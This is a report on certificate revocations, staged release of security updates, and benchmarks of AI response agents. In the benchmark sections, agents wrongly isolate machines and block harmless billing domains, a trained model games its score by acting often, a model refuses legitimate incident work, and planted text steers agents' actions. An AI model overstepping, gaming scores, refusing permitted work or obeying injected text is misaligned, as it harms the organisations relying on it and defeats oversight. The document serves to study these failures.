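DigiCert made ARI its main remedy. The company first listed the due date as 19 January 2038, evidently a placeholder, and corrected it to December 2024 after commenters noticed. DigiCert's ARI now works, but only for certificates it manages through ACME. Sectigo's version covers all its certificates, so customers who still install them by hand can at least have monitoring software alert them. In 2024 Google's team thought that too few authorities and customers used ARI for it to make much difference in a large revocation.

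Shorter certificate lifetimes should push more organisations to automate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum passed *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), with 25 certificate authorities in favour, five abstaining and none against. The ballot cuts the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 by 2029, according to Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025). Sectigo sells software for managing certificates, so it profits from the change. An organisation that now replaces a certificate about once a year will have to replace it about eight times a year, which few will want to do by hand.

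With shorter lifetimes, faulty certificates will also expire sooner without being revoked. If an authority issues certificates at a steady rate, the average one has half its life left when someone finds a fault. That is 199 days for certificates that last 398 days, and about 24 days for those that last 47. But a broken renewal system will take a site down within weeks instead of months, so organisations will have to monitor that system too.

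Extending the deadline from one day to five would help an operator who needs three days, but not one who never saw the warning. The authority can also use up much of the extra time. Let's Encrypt had five days, but its customers had only about two between its announcement and the deadline, and hundreds of thousands of certificates still in use had not been replaced by then. A longer deadline also gives more time to anyone who holds a stolen key. The August 2026 text instead shortens the deadline to 24 hours for failed CAA checks, the fault at Let's Encrypt.

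Ryan Dickson, of Google's team, suggested what may be a better way to avoid needless revocations. Software could pass several different domain checks when it first requests a certificate. If one check later turned out to be flawed, the others would still prove control of the domain, and the certificate could stay in use. DigiCert's engineers put the idea on their list of future work. It would have saved certificates in 2024 without anyone having to judge whose circumstances were exceptional.

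### When there is nothing to replace them with

Automation helps only if another certificate is available. According to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026), the Japanese certificate authority GlobalSign began revoking certificates of Russian companies in June 2026 to comply with American and European sanctions, and the first wave covered an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 domains. Some owners moved to HARICA, a Greek authority, which then revoked certificates as well. CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026) reports 10,974 revocations at about 1,300 organisations since July, 4,830 of them by GlobalSign and 3,456 by HARICA. These figures come from a Russian domain registrar and a Russian certificate authority, which have an interest in promoting domestic certificates.

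According to TechRadar, GlobalSign's Russian branch blamed new Forum rules. The Forum's list of reasons for revocation does not mention sanctions, but it does cover any reason an authority writes into its own policy. Seven large Russian banks ended up with certificates from a state authority that no mainstream browser trusts. Faster software would not have helped them, because their previous authorities would no longer serve them.

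On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eight intermediate authorities, which the Indian company eMudhra had set up to issue certificates on its behalf, had private keys so weak that anyone could work them out almost instantly. *How a flaw in eMudhra's digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that eMudhra revoked them and that browser makers blocked them. The revocation itself broke nothing because eMudhra had not used the eight to issue any certificates to customers. Acting quickly was clearly right, since an attacker with one of the keys could have impersonated almost any website.

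eMudhra then left the global website certificate business, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Its customers will need another authority, and those whose software can already request certificates from a second one should find the move easy.

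## Release speed and staged rollout

Detection content arrives without warning, whereas certificate authorities give website owners some notice before a bulk revocation. McAfee, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each caused a major outage with a change they released to all their customers at once. Companies hurry these releases because customers are exposed to new attacks until the content that would stop them arrives. Sending an update to a few computers first limits the damage if it is faulty, but delays protection for everyone else if it is good.

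### How fast attackers use new flaws

On 3 December 2025, React's developers disclosed the flaw that prompted Cloudflare's emergency changes that month. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit it within hours. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable server with one web request. By 17:00 UTC on 11 December, Cloudflare's rules against the flaw had matched 582 million requests, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Some of this traffic was probably harmless, since many requests carried the names of security teams or testing tools, though attackers can fake these names.

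Most flaws attract attackers more slowly. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the time between each flaw's publication and the first evidence of attacks:

| First evidence of attacks | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
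| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In both 2025 and the first half of 2026, about 60 per cent of the flaws had no known attacks for at least a month after publication. A vendor loses almost nothing by taking four hours to release a detection for one of these. Release speed matters most for flaws that attackers first use within days of publication. VulnCheck found 80 flaws first attacked 1 to 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) nevertheless describes early exploitation as steady, because it combines all flaws attacked within 31 days into one figure.

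Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, look more alarming. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before a fix was available. In 2018 the average was 63 days after, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's median was 80 days after publication in early 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The figures probably differ because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers took up years later, while a few flaws used long before anyone else knew of them can pull down an average like Mandiant's.

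Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. All these companies sell protection and benefit from a sense of urgency, but Garrity concludes that fears about flaws discovered with AI are stronger than the evidence supports.

Detection content is most useful before a computer's owner has installed the fix for a flaw. Garrity cites a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. A four-hour release would take up about six per cent of that time.

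### How a staged release works

Companies differ in the details, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Engineers choose measurements that would reveal a fault, such as the number of crashes, and set a limit for each. They also decide what to do if a measurement passes its limit.
2. The company installs the update on its own computers.
3. It sends the update to a small group of customers' computers, often called a canary group after the birds that warned miners of gas.
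4. It waits while the group's measurements come in. CrowdStrike calls this "bake-in time".
5. If a measurement passes its limit, the system stops the release and returns the group to the previous version.
6. Otherwise the company adds a larger group and repeats steps 4 and 5 until every computer has the update.

Cloudflare requires each team to define its measurements, schedule and response to a failure before a release. Some services wait longer between groups, and others stop a rollout at a lower error rate, even though this causes more unnecessary halts.

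A frequently updated product can have several releases rolling out at once. CrowdStrike sends out content 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, so if each release took four hours, about two would usually overlap. If computers that have received both start to crash, staff may have to withdraw both before they know which one is at fault.

### Comparing the two costs

A staged release reduces the damage from a faulty update:

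systems harmed = fleet size × share released before the halt

It also lets through attacks that the update would have stopped:

protection lost = attack rate × delay × share not yet updated

Suppose a vendor protects 10 million computers and, across all of them, 10 attacks an hour succeed that only the new update would stop. The vendor releases the update in four stages:

| Computers with the update | Wait before the next stage | Computers harmed if staff stop a faulty update here | Attacks that succeed during the wait |
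|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 1 hour | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 (1%) | 1 hour | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 (10%) | 2 hours | 1,000,000 | 18 |
| 10,000,000 (100%) | None | 10,000,000 | 0 |

If the fault shows up in the first group, the update harms 10,000 computers instead of 10 million. But the vendor doesn't know in advance which updates are faulty, so it has to delay all of them, and each delay allows about 38 successful attacks.

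Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes every computer that receives it. At 11 updates a day, that is one bad update about every two and a half years. Releasing everything at once would crash an average of 1,000 computers per update, and the staged release would crash an average of one. For each update, the vendor therefore accepts 38 successful attacks to avoid 999 crashes, which is worthwhile unless an attack does more than about 26 times as much harm as a crash.

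To find the delay at which the two costs are equal, suppose the vendor uses only the first group and then releases to everyone. Each hour of waiting lets through about 10 attacks, so the attacks equal the 999 avoided crashes after 100 hours. That assumes an attack and a crash do the same harm. More generally:

break-even delay = (chance of a fault × harm from a crash) ÷ (attacks per computer per hour × harm from an attack)

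Fleet size does not appear in the formula, because a fleet ten times as large has ten times as many crashes and ten times as many attacks. The attack rate and the relative harm make a great difference:

| Successful attacks per hour across 10 million computers | Break-even delay if an attack does as much harm as a crash | Break-even delay if it does ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 hours | 10 hours |
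| 100 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

A ransomware attack can do far more than ten times the harm of a crash, because it can spread from one computer to a whole company. Staff also have less time to step in than they used to. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the attackers handing their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

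Even so, the table is a weak argument for skipping the first group in an emergency. The wait only has to be long enough for a fault to appear and the vendor to notice it. The CrowdStrike file crashed computers soon after they received it, so a few minutes on 10,000 computers would probably have exposed the fault.

The inputs in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have not said what share of their updates are faulty or how many attacks each update stops. Still, the example suggests that a vendor should shorten the wait for more urgent updates. But companies tend to use emergency release procedures for routine changes if nobody stops them, as Cloudflare did with the firewall rule that caused its 2019 outage.

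### Faults that a staged release can miss

Some faults cause harm only after the vendor has stopped waiting for problems to appear in the first group. An update might damage a file that Windows reads only at startup, so a computer would work normally until its next restart. If the first group were 10,000 servers that restart about once a month, only about 14 would restart in the first hour, and the vendor might see too few failures to stop the release. Restarting test computers after each update would easily catch this. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, the security vendor's account of its release process, includes startup tests for product updates. Defender's removal of the DigiCert certificates in 2026 carried a similar risk, because errors could take days to appear.

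A fault can also depend on an unusual combination of software or hardware. Suppose it affects one computer in 10,000, or 1,000 in the example fleet. A first group of 10,000 computers chosen at random has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. The second stage, of 100,000, would include about ten. But if those 100,000 computers normally have 50 crashes an hour, ten more would look like normal variation. The 1,000 affected computers might all belong to one hospital, which would lose every machine while the vendor's crash figures barely changed.

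David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told CRN that vendors need the right mix of locations and hardware in each rollout group to avoid false assumptions. Volunteers may not provide that mix, because the organisations most willing to test an update early are unlikely to have the oldest or most unusual computers.

The measurements may also depend on the software that has failed. A crashed computer can't report the crash, so a vendor that counts only error reports could mistake a group of crashed computers for a healthy one. Counting the computers that still check in is safer, but normal variation can hide small faults. CrowdStrike's count varies by about one per cent from week to week. If a group of 10,000 varied as much, a fault that stopped 50 computers would not stand out.

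Some failures produce no errors, such as the false bot scores from Cloudflare's old proxy in November 2025. Antivirus software likewise records a wrongful quarantine as a successful detection, so a sudden rise in detections could mean either a mistake or a real outbreak. CrowdStrike intends its staged releases to limit problems such as a surge in false positives, but someone first has to establish that the detections are false. Halting a release during a real outbreak would withhold protection when customers most need it.

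Stages also achieve little if they follow each other too quickly, which is probably why they did not stop Google's faulty blocklist in 2009.

### What vendors must do, and what they have promised

The US government has issued advice but no binding rule on staged release. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, encourages software makers to test updates with their own staff, then with a few customers, and then more widely. It covers configuration updates as well as code. It also recommends setting acceptable error rates in advance, having an automatic breaker or emergency stop button to halt a release, and studying near misses as carefully as real incidents.

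CISA's guidance leaves the speed of each release to the company, which has to weigh urgent fixes against routine ones. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google contributed to the guidance, so it probably reflects what large vendors thought they could do.

Microsoft has more leverage, through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus companies. The programme's public membership conditions from around 2024 required yearly certification by an independent testing laboratory but contained no rule on how to release updates. Version 3.0 requires members to release security updates gradually, in groups, and monitor the results. Members also have to test how they would respond to an incident, according to Microsoft.

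CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it had met all the new standards. Weston told CRN that dozens of vendors had done so, while others were still working on it. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, partly because members sign a non-disclosure agreement with Microsoft. In an unusually open document, WatchGuard describes four release channels, from internal testing to general distribution, and says that staff can pause a release if the software fails to load properly. But it gives no group sizes, waiting times or error limits, so a reader can't tell whether the process would stop a bad update after it reached a hundred computers or a million.

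Microsoft sends its monthly Defender updates to volunteers first, and then to between 10 and 100 per cent of everyone else, according to a 2024 version of its documentation. Daily detection updates have separate controls. Microsoft has also said that it monitors false positives within each group before it widens a release. A first group of any reasonable size should have revealed the faulty DigiCert detection in May 2026, yet it reached computers around the world. Published accounts don't explain whether Microsoft skipped the stages for that update, moved through them too fast or misread the alerts.

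CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when to receive content updates, which they could not do before the crash. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress in September 2024 that customers could take the updates early, take them at general release, or wait, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. CrowdStrike's documentation shows that administrators can make this choice separately for each category of content and can add a delay in hours.

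Meyers acknowledged that customers who delay updates have older information about threats. Delaying also helps only if other customers install the update first. If every customer chose a 24-hour delay, they would all receive a faulty update together a day later unless CrowdStrike's own testing caught it. CISA warns that staying on old versions creates its own risks, and it wants vendors to make updates reliable enough that customers don't feel the need to do so.

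### Withdrawing a change and repairing the damage

Stopping a bad update doesn't repair the computers that already have it. The times in this table run from the start of each incident or, for Cloudflare's November outage, from the first customer errors:

| Case | Time to spread | Time to withdraw or stop it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Hours | Just under 5 hours | No overall figure, about 30 minutes' work per PC |
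| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Up to 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 99% after ten days |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Seconds | 25 minutes | 27 minutes, with the firewall back after 70 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Seconds for each file | About 3 hours | More than 5½ hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | About a minute | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A quarter of address ranges in 50 minutes | 50 minutes | About 5 hours |
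| Defender certificates, 2026 | Not published | About 11 hours | Automatic on most computers, no end time published |
| Railway's suspension, 2026 | Almost immediate | 9 to 19 minutes | About 8 hours |

Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the change when the change had cut off the systems that needed repair or destroyed something they relied on. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair computers that could not start, and Railway had to restart everything that had run under its account. In December 2025, by contrast, Cloudflare's servers could still receive a new setting, and service returned a minute after staff reversed the change.

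Withdrawing a faulty release was sometimes slow. Microsoft took about 11 hours to correct the Defender detection, but most computers could then repair themselves. In 2019, Cloudflare took longer to withdraw its release because its own login system was down.

When a faulty update stops computers from starting, limiting the first group to receive it helps more than withdrawing it faster. If CrowdStrike's file spread at a steady rate, withdrawing it in half the time would still have left more than four million computers to repair. Releasing it to 10,000 computers first would have left at most that many to repair, provided that staff noticed the crashes before widening the release.

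Microsoft has also tried to speed up repairs. In June 2025 it said quick machine recovery, which lets it send a fix to a Windows 11 computer that cannot start properly, would become generally available later that summer. The computer receives the fix through Windows' built-in recovery environment, so a technician doesn't have to visit it. The feature would probably have helped in 2024, at least for computers that could still connect to the internet from that environment. It is on by default in Windows 11 Home, but administrators decide whether to turn it on in the Pro and Enterprise editions, which most large organisations use.

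## How AI agents perform when they can contain threats

A vendor can try an update on 10,000 computers first because every computer gets the same update. An AI agent makes a new decision about each alert, so a trial shows only how it handled the alerts in that trial. Researchers have begun to test agents on staged attacks with known right answers. The agents usually find the real threat, but those that can act on it often cut off something harmless as well.

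### What a response agent does

A response agent is an AI agent with response authority. It might handle an incident like this:

1. An endpoint sensor raises an alert because an employee's laptop has run an unusual program.
2. The agent reads the alert and searches the logs for anything else the laptop did, such as signing in to a file server.
3. It forms a hypothesis, for instance that the employee opened a malicious attachment and an attacker now has their password.
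4. It looks for evidence for or against this, starting with the email that carried the attachment.
5. It isolates the laptop, resets the employee's account or blocks the internet domain that the program contacted.
6. It writes a report for the security team.

A wrong choice at step 5 can cause an outage. If the agent isolates the file server as well as the laptop, everyone who keeps files on the server loses access to them. Blocking the wrong domain can cut a company off from its payroll provider.

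### OpenSec's simulated incidents

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator for testing AI agents that can contain threats. The agent investigates by searching logs and opening alerts and emails. It can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it has 15 steps before the incident ends. Another language model plays the attacker, who sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to a second machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out.

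Some of the evidence is misleading. Each item of evidence has a label showing how far to trust its source, and every incident contains planted text meant to steer the agent. A fixed program compares the agent's actions with the correct answer, so an agent gets no credit for writing that it should isolate a machine if it doesn't do so.

Barnes calls each simulated incident an episode and uses these measures:

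| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of episodes in which the agent takes at least one containment action |
| False-positive rate | Share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action |
| Correct containment rate | Share of the right targets that the agent contains |
| Time to first containment | Step at which the agent first contains something |
| Time to report | Step at which the agent submits its report |
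| Evidence-gated action rate | Share of containment actions taken after the agent has fetched trusted evidence about the target |
| Blast radius | Wrong containment actions per episode or, in later results, wrong actions divided by correct ones |
| Injection violation rate | Share of episodes in which the agent uses planted text in an action |

OpenSec's false-positive rate is the share of episodes in which an agent takes at least one wrong containment action, so isolating one wrong machine counts the same as isolating three. For intrusion prevention systems, the rate is the share of legitimate sessions blocked. Barnes's web article, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), describes the OpenSec rate as the share of episodes the models "should have left alone". That is misleading, because every episode includes a real attack and the agent should contain part of what it finds.

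### Eight models with containment tools

The preprint covers four models, and the article extends the test to eight, with 40 episodes each. This table converts the article's percentages into numbers of episodes:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Episodes with containment and no mistake | Wrong actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0.79 |
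| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 7 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 11 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 15 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0.69 |

According to the article, every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the models made mistakes by also containing things that were not threats. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless domains with names that suggested a billing site or a staff portal. In a real company, blocking a billing site could stop invoices from going out.

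GPT-5.2 contained something in every episode and had a false-positive rate of 82.5 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5 per cent of episodes and had a false-positive rate of 45 per cent. Its rate was lower because it did nothing in 15 episodes, and the attacker got the data out in all 15. Each model contained something without a mistake in only seven episodes.

The last column of the table supports this reading. If the ratios compare totals across all episodes, about 31 per cent of each model's containment actions were wrong, a precision of roughly 69 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 acted less often but no more accurately. GPT-5.2 Codex had the highest precision, at about 83 per cent.

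These figures probably overstate how well the agents would perform in daily use. Every OpenSec episode contains an attack, while most alerts in a real company do not involve one, and precision falls when attacks are rare.

According to the preprint, most of the models triggered nearly every containment action available to them, but its figures are milder. The four models averaged between 1.15 and 1.40 wrong actions per episode, and none took more than three in any episode. One wrong action can still be serious if it isolates a database server.

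### Why the models acted too readily

The article's explanation is that the models had learned standard incident procedures in training and followed them without checking whether they fitted the case. All eight began with nearly the same sequence of steps, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because an agent with only three investigative tools has few sensible ways to begin. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked the same kinds of harmless domains, which is better evidence.

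A second explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and don't reward them for holding back when the evidence is unclear. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because companies publish little about how they train their models.

The results give little support for the idea that making agents look at evidence before they act would reduce false positives. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the highest evidence-gated action rates, at 72.2 and 62.6 per cent, but also the two highest false-positive rates. The evidence-gated measure counts whether the agent fetched trusted evidence about a machine, not whether that evidence showed an intrusion, so it can include cases where an agent reads a server's ordinary logs and then isolates the server.

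Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the simulator's score. It took a containment action in 75 per cent of episodes and a wrong one in 70 per cent. The score subtracts half a point for each wrong action, up to a limit, but nothing for failing to contain an attacker. A model can therefore raise its score by acting often despite the penalties, and Barnes concludes that this one did so.

Planted text that resembled ordinary security notices or log entries also affected the models' actions in 15 to 45 per cent of episodes, depending on the model.

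### How far to trust the OpenSec figures

OpenSec is one researcher's work, and its published figures have changed. GPT-5.2 had a false-positive rate of 97 per cent in the preprint of 3 February 2026 and 82.5 per cent in the article. Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 72 per cent in the preprint and 45 per cent in the article. Neither document explains the difference, though the set of evaluation incidents grew from 40 to 60 between the two, which may account for part of it. With 40 episodes per model, chance can move a rate by up to about 15 percentage points, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

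The test settings may also have made the models look worse than they would in a well-built product. OpenSec (2026), the project's results page, lists a limit of 600 tokens (about 450 words) per reply. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without the extra reasoning they can do before answering, while Kimi K2.5 reasoned by default. The instructions also listed every containment tool with usage examples, which may have encouraged the agents to use the tools.

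No human analysts took the same test, so the results do not show that agents do worse than people. An experienced analyst with 15 steps and misleading evidence might also isolate the wrong machine. The newest models in the article date from February 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. These doubts least affect the finding that a model can find the real threat almost every time and still contain the wrong things.

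### Understanding a compromised computer

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents understand an intrusion that has already happened. The researchers broke into ten cloud computers over real network connections and saved a copy of each disk. They gave 23 models these copies, plus alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to explain the attack and write a plan for removing the intruder and repairing the computer. The agents did not carry out their plans, so the test covers diagnosis and planning but not containment.

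Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing to find or fix. Three language models graded the reports. A human expert graded a sample without seeing the models' scores, and the two sets of grades agreed closely.

No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten computers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, with 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for planning. These averages exclude one case, a worm that spread through a malicious software package, which the model refused to work on. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its scores to about 71 and 59 per cent. A model that refuses to act cannot disconnect anything, but in a real attack its refusal would leave the intruder in place.

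The security product's alerts covered only 30 to 40 per cent of the attackers' actions, and the models tended to follow the alerts and miss what the attackers had hidden elsewhere on the disk. On average, the models scored 75.4 per cent for finding malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8 per cent for finding the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a restart. A conventional scanner scored only 2.1 per cent for finding those mechanisms.

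More important for outages, the models' plans rarely recommended checking whether normal services still worked after the clean-up. If an agent carried out such a plan, it could break a customer's website and report the incident as closed.

SecRespond doesn't measure how often an agent would judge a healthy computer to be compromised, because all ten computers in the test had been attacked. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models scored near the top. The company's interest in the results is another reason for an independent group to repeat the test.

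### Vendors' tests

Security vendors, which benefit if customers trust agents, also publish accuracy figures. Cribl (2026), which sells software for handling logs, gave 14 models the same 30 simulated incidents in August. The best, Grok 4.6, scored 80.7 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. The score is the average share of diagnostic conditions that a model's reports met, such as naming the right component, not the share of incidents it solved.

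Cribl allowed each model an hour and its maximum reasoning, which is much closer to how a company would use an agent than OpenSec's short replies. But the test covered only diagnosis, not containment. Cribl included some harmless incidents to see whether agents would invent a cause, but its announcement doesn't include a separate score for them. That score would have been the most useful for judging the risk of wrongful containment.

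Elastic, another security vendor, tests models on 21 requests about one simulated intrusion, giving them live tools that can look up a file, open a case or create a chat channel. Some models declared a file malicious or clean without looking it up. Elastic caps answers with no supporting check at 6 points out of 10, however well they read. It also found that model rankings changed with the task, so a model that searches logs well may be mediocre at carrying out a response in the right order.

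The intrusion in Elastic's test is always genuine, and the correct response to a confirmed threat is to escalate, so the test can catch an agent that does too little more easily than one that does too much. Academic work has a related gap. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a substantial group of autonomous defence agents that researchers have evaluated in simulated networks, where no payroll run or hospital ward depends on the systems. In one simulated contest, an agent built only on a language model matched the strongest agent specially trained for it.

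### What security teams report

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security team members at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many already used language models to write reports and summarise threat news. Most wanted a person to check the output before it took effect.

One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. The model only raised flags, so the mistake wasted some of the staff's time. If it had been allowed to block the transfers, the company could have gone without backups until somebody noticed.

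The interviewees disagreed about automatic containment. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Waiting a day is reasonable for one employee's account, but not for an account that a hospital's booking system uses to reach its database.

The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that the number of alerts made automation essential, and that the company already used a language model for parts of its incident response. The chief's example was sorting "impossible travel" alerts, which are raised when one account signs in from two distant places within a short time. Sorting these alerts is a much smaller step than locking the accounts.

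Many security teams may not be using language models for containment decisions. Thurner and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one security centre asked language models over ten months. Most were about understanding something, such as an unfamiliar command, and few concerned high-stakes decisions.

Most of the interviewees wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. As with intrusion prevention systems, that preference suits a tool that only raises alerts but not one that acts on them. A company that starts with an assistant and later lets it act would have to change this setting, and could easily forget to.

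Human review can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. The manager with the backup problem described how people skip a review once because the model is usually right, then skip it again, until the model is in effect making the decisions. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check the output. Careless use may be more common than they reported, because they were describing their own habits and, as volunteers, were probably more interested in language models than most security staff.

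The manager also warned that a mistaken model could block a business partner's domain or isolate a critical server, but didn't report that this had happened. The interviews and benchmarks weren't designed to collect reports of outages, so they can't show whether a response agent has already caused one. Companies also have little reason to publicise such a mistake if it affected only their own staff.

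### How agent errors differ from signature errors

A faulty signature, such as McAfee's in 2010, makes the same mistake every time, so an engineer can reproduce it. An AI agent may handle an alert correctly once and wrongly the next time, because language models usually generate text partly at random and an early difference can change what follows. Cribl ran every test three times for this reason.

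| | Signature | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same input twice | Same verdict | Possibly a different decision |
| What the verdict depends on | The file or traffic | Also the logs it read, their order, its instructions and what it knows about the company |
| Testing before release | Scan a collection of known-good files | Run many situations many times |
| What one error affects | Every machine with the matched item | Usually one incident, unless the same error recurs |
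| Correction | Withdraw or edit the signature | Change the instructions, data or model, then test again |

Random errors are hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a server 1 per cent of the time it sees a certain harmless alert. A tester who runs that alert 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, for this kind of alert alone. If a company gets 1,000 such alerts a day, the agent will wrongly isolate about ten servers daily.

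Context also makes testing harder. A vendor can't fully test how an agent will treat a customer's nightly backups without knowing that customer's schedule. Barnes found that models were less likely to contain anything when the simulated evidence lacked realistic source labels, so a crude test could make an agent look safer than it is.

Some agent errors follow a pattern. GPT-5.2 blocked billing and staff domains regularly enough that a company could find the problem in a trial, and an administrator could bar the agent from blocking them. Such errors are easier to catch than random ones but can do more damage, because agents built on the same model may all make them.

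Unlike signatures, agents can also use explanations. An administrator can tell an agent when the backups run, and the agent can look up a certificate's fingerprint before it trusts another product's alarm. But instructions can have side effects. When Wang and colleagues gave models a written routine based on how experts handle incidents, GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer rose from 26 to 83 per cent. The same routine lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on another computer, probably because the model stopped looking once it had covered everything the routine listed.

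Changing the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour even more. In SecRespond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a detection rate of 74.7 per cent, compared with 69.7 for Sonnet 4.5. In OpenSec, Sonnet 4.6 responded to every attack, while Sonnet 4.5 failed to respond to 15. But Sonnet 4.6 wrongly contained something in 37 episodes, compared with 18 for Sonnet 4.5. A company that chose the newer model for its better detection could roughly double the number of incidents in which its agent cut off something harmless.

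## Shared errors and independent errors

An AI agent that wrongly isolates a server harms the company that owns it, whereas a faulty file in a CrowdStrike update stopped millions of computers in one morning. Supporters of letting agents respond to threats on their own can cite this difference, but it favours agents only if those in different organisations make their mistakes independently. They may not, because they have a good deal in common.

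### A model of failing together

Suppose N organisations each run an agent, and each agent has a probability p of causing an outage on a given day. The correlation between two organisations, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is 0 if their outages are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same days. If every pair has the same correlation:

mean number failing = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

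The variance measures how much the number swings from day to day, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a swing. Each organisation adds p(1 − p) to the variance by itself and ρp(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 others it pairs with, which explains the part in square brackets.

If each of 10,000 organisations has a probability p = 0.001 of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail per day whatever the correlation between failures. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and 30 or more organisations would fail together about one day in four million. At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 32. If the errors are fully shared, all 10,000 organisations fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days.

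If 10,000 organisations each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and the correlation between any two failing is only 0.01, then one failure raises every other organisation's chance of failing that day to 1.1 per cent. The expected number of other failures is then about 110, compared with about ten if failures were independent.

Adding more organisations doesn't reduce the risk from shared errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that agents sharing one model have a common exposure that stays above a minimum, however many agents there are. In the formula, if errors are independent, the share of organisations that fail on a given day varies less as the number of organisations, N, grows. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation of that share never drops below about 0.3 per cent, which is three times the average share.

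### Why failing together costs more

Victims of a simultaneous failure compete for the same help. Suppose outside specialists can repair 100 organisations a day. If K organisations fail together, they wait an average of K ÷ 200 days, so the total wait grows with the square of K. The average of K² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so a higher correlation lengthens the queue even though the mean stays at ten:

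| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Average wait per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.01 | 32 | 13 hours |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 days |
| 1 | 316 | 50 days |

The repair rate is invented, and the table ignores any queue left over from the day before. Organisations' own staff would also do much of the work, as they did after the CrowdStrike crash. But halving or doubling the rate changes every wait in the same proportion, so the ratio between the rows stays the same.

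A shared error can also affect fallbacks. A hospital that loses its systems can send ambulances to a neighbouring hospital, but not if the same error has disabled that hospital's systems too. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Raghavan and Schneier (2024) report that the July 2024 outage disrupted emergency call systems, factories and courthouses, among others, and led to nearly 7,000 cancelled flights. They blame companies for sacrificing resilience for expediency.

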